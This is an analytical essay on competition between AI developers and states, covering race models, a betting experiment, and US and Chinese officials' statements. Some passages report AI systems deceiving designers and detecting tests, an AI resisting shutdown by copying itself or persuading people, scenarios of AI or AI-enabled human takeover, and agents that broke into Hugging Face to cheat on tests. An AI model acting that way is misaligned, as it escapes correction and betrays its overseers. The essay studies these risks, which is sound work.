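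Supporters of a ruler know what they pay in tax and can tell when he takes too much, whereas a camp can only estimate the risk from its AI. This makes the trap worse, because a developer can exceed the tolerated risk without anyone outside the company noticing, and perhaps without noticing it itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI would have reason to deceive its designers, and that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. They also worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have bred complacency about nuclear deterrence.

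Experts do not agree on the size of the risk either. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts experts partly by whether they expect the first developers of superintelligence to keep control of it. The "dominance" group expects that they will, although many of its members still see a significant probability of catastrophe. The "extinction" group expects loss of control and thinks that competition makes it more likely by encouraging developers to neglect safety. A camp that wants to keep its AI can therefore find respected experts whose estimates of p are low enough to justify it, while a camp that wants to withdraw can find support from others.

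Irreversibility raises the stakes on both sides of the decision. In the model of rulers, a group that loses power may regain it. If it never could, the fear gap in the earlier worked example would rise from about 3.57 to 10. AI might make a rival's victory permanent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that rulers who seize power with AI could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. A camp that believes its rival could do this will tolerate more risk than one that expects another chance at power.

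Loss of control may be just as permanent, which is a reason for caution that supporters of a greedy ruler do not have, but it also makes delay dangerous. A camp may plan to keep its AI for now and switch if it sees clearer signs of trouble. Rendall and colleagues consider it a fallacy that people could always shut a superintelligent AI down, since it would have a strong incentive to stop them and might spread copies of itself or talk them out of it. They think the only chance to stop such an AI would come before it reached superintelligence. The camp may not know when it has missed that chance, so it is likely to underestimate the risk of waiting.

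### No tie between an AI and its backers

The politics of fear also depends on a lasting tie between the ruler and his group. In a footnote, Padró i Miquel says that group members must find it very hard to change their identity, and that the ruler must be able to commit to relying on the same base of support in the future. He thinks ethnic allegiance in Africa and elsewhere meets both conditions. This tie makes supporters confident that their own greedy ruler will still treat them better than the rival group's ruler would.

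An AI has no such tie to the camp that backs it, because it does not belong to the group. Once it can manage without the camp's electricity, chips and legal protection, nothing obliges it to keep favouring the camp, even if it promised to. Goldstein discusses a related problem with bargains between people and AI systems. If the AI's abilities keep growing, both sides can expect the terms to change later, so neither can easily rely on an agreement made now.

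Without such a tie, a camp has less reason to keep an AI it distrusts. A Kikuyu farmer could reasonably expect a corrupt Kikuyu president to build more roads in his district than a corrupt Kalenjin one. An American has no comparable reason to prefer an escaped, misaligned AI from California to one from Beijing. The formula therefore gives loss of control the same value whoever built the AI. A camp that expects its own AI to remain partly loyal after escaping would assign loss of control a value above 0 and tolerate more risk, but it would need evidence of that loyalty.

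The people who own an obedient AI may also stop depending on the rest of their camp. Forethought observes that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all, including the ruler's closest allies. A group whose ruler no longer needed it could not threaten to oust him, so the support condition would stop protecting its members. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* similarly argues that an aligned superintelligence could defeat any opposition to whoever controlled it. One reader objects that this assumes a single actor gains decisive control before anyone else can respond.

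If this danger is real, most members of a camp should value their own side's safe win at less than 1. If they value it at 0.5 because their own leaders might take all power for themselves, and the other numbers stay the same, the risk they tolerate falls from 41% to 31%. If they think their own leaders would treat them no better than the rival's would, and so value both safe outcomes at 0.25, the tolerated risk falls to 11%. That is still above the safer AI's 2%, but only because the rival's AI has a 20% chance of escaping. The leaders would still value winning at 1 and tolerate 41%. A camp that acts as a single decision-maker may therefore take a risk that suits its leaders but not most of its members.

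### Rival humans or a misaligned AI

All the cases so far assume that living under the rival is better than losing control to an AI. Some people doubt this. Davidson (2025) compares world takeover by an AI with takeover by a person or small group using AI in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. He leans toward thinking that takeover by the AI would be less bad.

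Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers choose what to reward in an AI and can monitor its behaviour, and even its thinking, much more closely. He considers current models more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He accepts that an AI which seizes power is probably worse than the average AI, because its training must have failed. But the training may have failed only to make the AI accept human control, while still giving it many of the values its developers intended. People who seize power are also more likely than average to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and some may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with alien goals might neglect people, but it would not want to torment them. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes than a human ruler, although he notes that a ruler who followed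 an AI's advice could avoid them equally well.

The strongest objections appear in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One reader argues that AI systems trained by trial and error routinely learn goals their trainers did not intend, so an AI that takes over would have unpredictable goals, many of which could lead to human extinction even if it didn't want to kill anyone. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond their physical needs involves other people, even if a tyrant mainly wants their fear. If humans survive under a terrible ruler, their situation may also improve one day, whereas extinction would rule that out.

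Another reader replies that nobody has ever had enough power for us to know what such a ruler would do. Past conquerors needed other people to fight and work for them, but a ruler with advanced AI could replace anyone he disliked. A third points out that some people might prefer extinction to living under a ruler who made them suffer severely.

Davidson identifies a weakness in his own argument. Developers may increasingly train AI systems on automatically graded tasks, which reward efficiency and persistence more than kindness. An AI with those drives might use the future for something people would find worthless. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their tests are more like these systems than the kind, honest ones on which he bases his optimism. But if AI can keep a ruler in power indefinitely, there is less hope that things will later improve under human rule. The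 comparison therefore depends mainly on how likely an escaped AI is to kill everyone and how likely a human ruler is to be cruel, and there is little direct evidence about either.

If life under a rival were worse than loss of control, r would be negative. With r at −0.5 and the other original numbers, the tolerated risk would rise from 41% to 71%. Warnings about the rival's AI would then lower the tolerated risk instead of raising it, because the camp would rather see that AI escape than live under the rival. If q rose to 0.6, for example, the tolerated risk would fall to 61%.

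But Davidson's argument concerns people who seize absolute power, whichever side they come from. Someone who accepts it should also assign a negative value to a takeover by their own leaders, and may then have little reason to prefer that their own side win. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, thinks the head of an AI company could plausibly use AI to become dictator. Its members put the chance at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over. In the group's fictional scenario, a chief executive secretly makes his company's AI loyal to himself and gradually takes control of the American government. Observers could not easily distinguish this from a scenario in which the AI exploits the chief executive and later turns on him, and he could not inspect its goals to find out.

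## How rivalry lowers the safety each side accepts

The tolerated-risk formula treats the danger of a camp's AI as fixed. But developers partly determine that danger when they decide how long to test a system and which precautions to skip, and a close rival gives them a reason to skip more. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents a small mathematical model of this pressure that many later studies of AI races draw on.

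### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that lowers its safety by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 to its score, but if it wins, a disaster is ten percentage points more likely.

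The larger µ is, the more skill matters. If µ is 10, the best team is usually so far ahead that no rival could catch it by skimping on safety. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the least careful one wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e is *enmity*, the term in race models for how much a competitor loses when another wins safely. It need not involve hatred or a leader who stirs up hostility. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the notation of the tolerated-risk formula, e equals 1 − r.

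### Why a leader gives up safety

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The runner-up compares two amounts:

- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. It can expect s(1 − e).
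- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability just under s − Δ, and it values that success at 1. It can expect almost s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep its place only if its safety is no higher than

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. It has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety of 0.5. The runner-up can then expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and no more than 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the runner-up could expect almost 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.36 by staying behind.

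The leader skips precautions because the runner-up would otherwise overtake it, even though the runner-up never does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the other's last cut. This resembles the amplification between groups in the model of rulers.

Both teams could gain from an arrangement that let the leader take full precautions without being overtaken. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's expected result would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.6. But the runner-up could get almost 0.8 by breaking the arrangement. With an enmity of 1, the runner-up would not gain from the leader's caution, since it regards a safe defeat as no better than a disaster. Enmity therefore makes the leader less careful and gives the runner-up less reason to want a careful leader.

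### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall chance of disaster when teams know less about each other. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They think this is close to the real situation in AI research, where organizations know their staff and budget but not how hard the problem is. In another version, each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

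| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. They can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so they weigh a modest average gain against a definite increase in risk. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has a much stronger reason to cut safety.

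Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but their detailed results are mixed. Once each team knows its own capability, learning the others' can make the race safer, as in the fourth row, where enmity and µ are both low. They also warn that secrecy can hinder trust, which rivals may need to agree on anything.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and the top two tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak, so the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1% with five.

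These percentages assume that giving up one unit of safety gains a team exactly one unit of speed. Nobody knows the real ratio, and some precautions may take a developer little time or even help it build a more reliable product. The direction of the results is more useful than their size: safety falls as enmity rises and as the gap between the leading teams narrows.

### People playing the race for money

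In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a game of this kind. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

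Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent, and 0.6 for choosing Safe against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone furthest received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

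The winner could still lose everything to a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected a maximum risk of 90% to make people more careful than one of 60%, but players chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds in both groups. They also expected people's general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

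Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment later. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than players in the other two groups. This comparison is less reliable because South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, other personal characteristics and the course of the game, they found no significant difference between the three risk levels.

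The prize helps explain why the higher risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe move creates only a 10% risk of a setback and is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe. But if both players always play Unsafe, each can expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both always play Safe.

An opponent's last move better predicted what people did. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The link was weaker in a second analysis, of the preregistered type, which accounted for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.3 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it, compared with 1.8 times in the main analysis, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some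 of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs that settled into risky play early on.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and only in an analysis that also accounted for first-round choices. In simpler analyses, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything. The findings on opponents' moves and on race position are both exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that neither shows that one round's move causes the next.

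### From players to laboratories and states

The experiment shows that many people will take a large risk in a race even if the risk falls on them alone. A taste for gambling made no measurable difference, which is evidence against the view that only reckless people cut safety. The experiment does not show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because all three treatments had a rival and the same prize, and no group played alone for comparison.

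Laboratories and governments also face a different decision from the players'. The winner of the game could lose only the money earned in it, but in a real race, loss of control would harm the loser too. This might make real actors more careful, because more is at stake, or less careful, because most of the harm would fall on other people. They also have safety staff, lawyers, critics and time to negotiate, while the players had two minutes per move and no way to make promises.

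The loser in the experiment missed a £2 prize and had nothing to fear from the winner, so the game tests only one of the three fears of a rival's AI, the fear of losing out. Officials who fear domination might follow an unsafe rival more readily than these players did, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

### The argument that the race defeats itself

In the model and in the experiment, somebody always wins, and players choose only how carefully to race. Katzke and Futerman add the possibility that nobody builds the system. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence would have to survive three dangers before it could benefit from winning, and that the premises used to justify the race make all three worse.

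A rival might attack before the project is complete. If superintelligence would undo a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, that power has reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres while it still can. It might instead steal the research and keep pace, and then the race would produce no lasting lead. A state could escape these dangers if its rival did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be little need to race. It could try to hide the project, but such large data centres are difficult to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

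The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman reason that only a sudden leap in ability could give one state a decisive military advantage. Control is also hardest during such a leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and researchers would have little time to devise new ones. Competition would also draw money and staff away from that work. The third danger is that, even if the state survived the first two, whoever controlled the AI could take power at home.

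They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one in two. The worse the race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less the states need to trust each other to hold back.

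Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would still race. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Building is then the smaller risk, even though it endangers everyone. If an agreement or better information lowered the 20% chance to less than 10%, the United States would prefer to hold back.

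Other researchers have since adopted or modified the argument. Rendall and colleagues restate it and add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American attempt to win such a race could provoke one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a series of game models to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

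### What a camp must believe to hold back

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a state must think loss of control would be before pausing serves its own interest. In their preprint, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, while pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be larger than 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster could be no worse than the most feared defeat.

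The table gives the value of C above which a state prefers to pause, according to their formulas. In the first three rows, the states are equally capable. In the last two, one state's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both pause.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, half the winner's advantage | 0.3 | 3.9 |
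| Equal states, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| State that is ahead | always | 1.4 |
| State that is behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma if they put C below 1.6, and in a trust dilemma if they put it between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each would pause without any assurance from the other. The thresholds fall if winning brings less of an advantage. They also fall if the states are less certain what it takes to build superintelligence, because cutting safety is then less likely to decide the race. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance makes teams more careful.

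A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If both states put C at 3, the leader will pause whatever happens, and its rival will race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". The leader's caution then doesn't stop the race, even if both governments agree exactly on the danger.

The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government considers loss of control several times worse than defeat by its main rival, which is what the model requires.

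The model and Katzke and Futerman's argument seem to lead to different conclusions about a government that considers domination as bad as extinction. In the model, such a government puts C at 0 if the winner takes everything, so it would race against an equal rival. Katzke and Futerman think it should prefer mutual restraint. When both states pause in the model, one still wins with a perfectly safe system and dominates the other, whereas in *The Manhattan Trap*, nobody has a superintelligence to fear if both hold back. A promise to develop AI more carefully may therefore be worth much less to such a government than a promise not to build the most dangerous systems.

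The argument that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating persuades a camp that wants security more than supremacy, believes it could lose control of its own system, and thinks its rival is reasonably likely to hold back. It does not persuade a camp that values dominance for its own sake, or one that expects its rival to build the system regardless and considers its own system safer. A camp that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology does not need the argument, because it has no reason to risk everything for superintelligence.

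Rivals also have to know enough about each other's beliefs. If one government takes loss of control seriously and its rival dismisses it, the rival will keep racing. The worried government then has to decide whether its own system is less dangerous than the one it expects its rival to build, as with the 10% and 20% risks, and it may race even though it is still just as worried.

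## Governments: the United States and China

Officials may refuse to slow AI down because they think the danger is small, or because they see a serious danger but fear a rival's lead more. Only the second reason matches the reasoning of the supporters in Padró i Miquel's model. New evidence about AI could persuade officials who think it is safe, but those who already accept the risk would need reassurance about the rival. American officials have expressed both views since 2025.

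### Hegseth on "imperfect alignment"

The clearest written example is an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the strategy to senior commanders on 9 January 2026. In it, he described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and, under the heading "Speed Wins", told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

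Hegseth does not define alignment. The technical sense, in which a misaligned AI pursues goals nobody intended, seems more likely because he is weighing the risks of adopting AI quickly. He could also have meant that offices should not wait until all their plans fit together. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he uses related words only for policies that agree with one another, as when he orders officials to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. Even in the technical sense, imperfect alignment can mean anything from a model that ignores part of an instruction to one that escapes control, and nothing in the memorandum suggests he had an escape in mind. He also never mentions China, only "adversaries" and "the enemy."

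Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. His orders list testing and certification among the possible "blockers" of rapid fielding and create a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also announced that the department would now treat barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as operational risks. An officer who holds a system back for further tests may then have to defend a delay that the department considers a risk.

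Trump's memorandum on AI and national security sets a stricter standard. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that military AI must be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable. Contracts must require suppliers to provide assurance of this. A government that fears a rival has good reason to insist on control, because a weapon that ignores orders is of little use. The choice is harder when nobody can show that a system is controllable and a rival is about to field something similar. In that case, Hegseth's sentence favours going ahead.

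### Vance, Trump and Bessent

Vice President JD Vance came closer to the model in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He did not dispute that AI might get out of control. His answer is an almost pure example of fear of replacement, though he was expressing uncertainty about a hypothetical case and did not announce a policy.

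Vance's best-known speech on AI, at the Paris summit three months earlier, appealed to other fears. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", which expresses a fear of losing out. He also raised a fear of domination, saying that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armies, surveillance and propaganda.

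President Trump mostly doubts the danger of AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to the Hong Kong news report *【ＡＩ】Anthropic CEO籲AI放緩發展，惟美國須保持優勢* (etnet, 2026), Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because whoever wins AI wins. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but complained that negative forces were hyping the issue. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report from 14 September in which Trump says that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. Leavy's UnHerd article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) endorsed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins.

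Trump's two claims are hard to reconcile. If AI is so powerful that whoever has the best version wins everything, it is not obvious why one capable president could easily restrain it. He may think AI will give its owner great power without ever having goals of its own, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July are evidence against that.

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* interprets his comments as aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he spoke to a House committee about combining innovation with safeguards, and warned that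 large AI laboratories might shape regulation to keep out competitors. He added that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology.

Later in September, a reporter asked Bessent whether he shared Trump's opposition to stricter oversight. He answered that people are responsible, not AI, according to reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*. In the same interview, he described talks with China about a channel for AI incidents and named uncontrolled agents among the greatest risks on which both sides could agree. In early October, he criticized "alarmism" about AI but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Bessent recognizes the dangers of both an escaped AI and a Chinese victory, but he has described the second in much stronger terms. He has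 not said what he would do if avoiding one made the other more likely.

American policy has been less consistent than this language suggests. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government is not consistently racing. A government that believed nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory would be unlikely to sell China chips that could help it win, unless it thought the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

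Fear of China has also led to opposite policies on safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites an Axios report in which President Biden's senior officials explained every move on AI as a way to keep China from winning the race. Biden restricted China's access to chips and issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his administration cites China as a reason for lighter regulation.

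### How much risk the fear could justify

None of these officials gave a probability for the danger they were accepting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw a comparison with "Better dead than Red" to predict that officials could accept a double-digit risk. They add that if several powers took this gamble at once, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

The tolerated-risk formula shows how such a figure could follow from Bessent's words. If nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, life under the rival is worth no more than loss of control, so r is 0. With the other invented numbers from the original example, the tolerated risk is then 51%. That example assumes a safer AI would halve the camp's chance of winning, from 0.8 to 0.4. If caution lowered the chance only to 0.7, the same official would tolerate a 14% risk, and if caution didn't lower it at all, 2%. People who fear China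 equally can therefore disagree about how much risk to accept because they disagree about how far caution would lower their chance of winning.

### The case that a Chinese lead is worse

In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* gives a fuller argument in its account of a debate between two teams. The team in favour of speed argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent. It said that if AI can give one great power a decisive advantage, the United States cannot wait for ideal legislation and is better off with an imperfect strategy now than a perfect one later.

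People can accept this argument even if they think AI is unsafe. The American government can test and repair American systems, and voters can replace that government if it does this badly. It has far less influence over Chinese systems, and a Chinese government that gained a decisive advantage might never have to give that advantage up. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, or expects to notice it in time, can therefore reasonably prefer the risks of American AI to those of Chinese AI.

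The case is stronger if China is close behind, because even a short American pause might then let Chinese companies take the lead. The Straits Times reports American worries about freely downloadable Chinese models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper to use. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (small units of text) from leading American models since at least late 2024. Developers can train a cheaper model on text generated by an existing model, a technique called distillation.

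But distillation also weakens the case, because a lead that a rival can copy so quickly may not be worth much risk. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. A country's strength also depends on manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control its own AI.

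Some people argue for racing on safety grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

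### Slowing down as far as the lead allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tries to take both dangers seriously. He considers earlier calls for a pause premature because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

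Yet Amodei does not want China to speed up while the United States slows down. According to etnet, he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a serious threat to the United States and the world, and he wants to preserve as much of the American lead as possible because it gives the country room to slow down. He would therefore ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop unauthorized distillation and improve security at AI companies. In terms of the tolerated-risk formula, he wants to reduce the replacement cost, because the further behind the rival is, the more cautious a camp can be without losing first place.

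A larger American lead over China would allow more caution. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee that China's top models trail American ones by several months or more. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto considers China too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger Western dominance. But a lead of months would not provide the one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain, unless his other measures also slowed China down.

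Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes this objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In the essay Lifland is responding to, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This implies that some level of danger would be unacceptable to him whatever China did, though he does not give a number.

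Amodei's plan may also make China harder to persuade. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, the trailing state is more reluctant to pause. If chip controls widen the American lead, the United States can slow down more safely, but China has less reason to join in. Anthropic expects the opposite, arguing in a paper on two possible worlds in 2028 that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if America keeps its advantage in computing power. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding such beliefs on faith and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic would also profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but does not refute them.

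### Whether the race is real

A third group of critics questions whether the two countries are racing at all. The Transformer article draws on its writer's research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell into how the technology industry has used the idea of a race. In 2018, when the US Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. While the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI were calling for more military spending on AI to counter China, they won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

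The article acknowledges that some who tell this story sincerely believe it. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about China. A company can profit from a real danger, so a financial motive doesn't make its warning false. But such motives do give officials a reason to seek evidence, particularly about China's aims, from people who don't stand to profit.

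Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, and they see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than during the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. Fear of a Chinese race would then have helped to cause one, much as happens through amplification in the model of rulers.

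Abiri leaves the question of the race aside and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it:

- **Speed produces a durable lead.** Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
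- **Rules seriously slow developers down.** He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites evidence from environmental regulation that well-designed rules can encourage innovation.
- **Being faster makes the country safer overall.** He expects deregulation to expose it to disinformation and cyberattacks now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

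The second assumption matters most for the trap. If safety rules slow a country down little or not at all, it doesn't have to choose between safety and staying ahead, however frightening its rival may be. Abiri's evidence supports this for moderate rules, such as clear liability or screening of DNA orders. It is much less relevant to a slowdown of a year or more, which is meant to delay development. His figures on the performance gap also predate the 2026 models, and benchmark scores measure only part of what makes one country's AI stronger than another's.

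### What China's government says and wants

In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that plan. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Both the 2017 plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative promote AI in manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services. But he noted that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defensive and offensive purposes. A country could build dangerous systems for those purposes without declaring superintelligence a goal.

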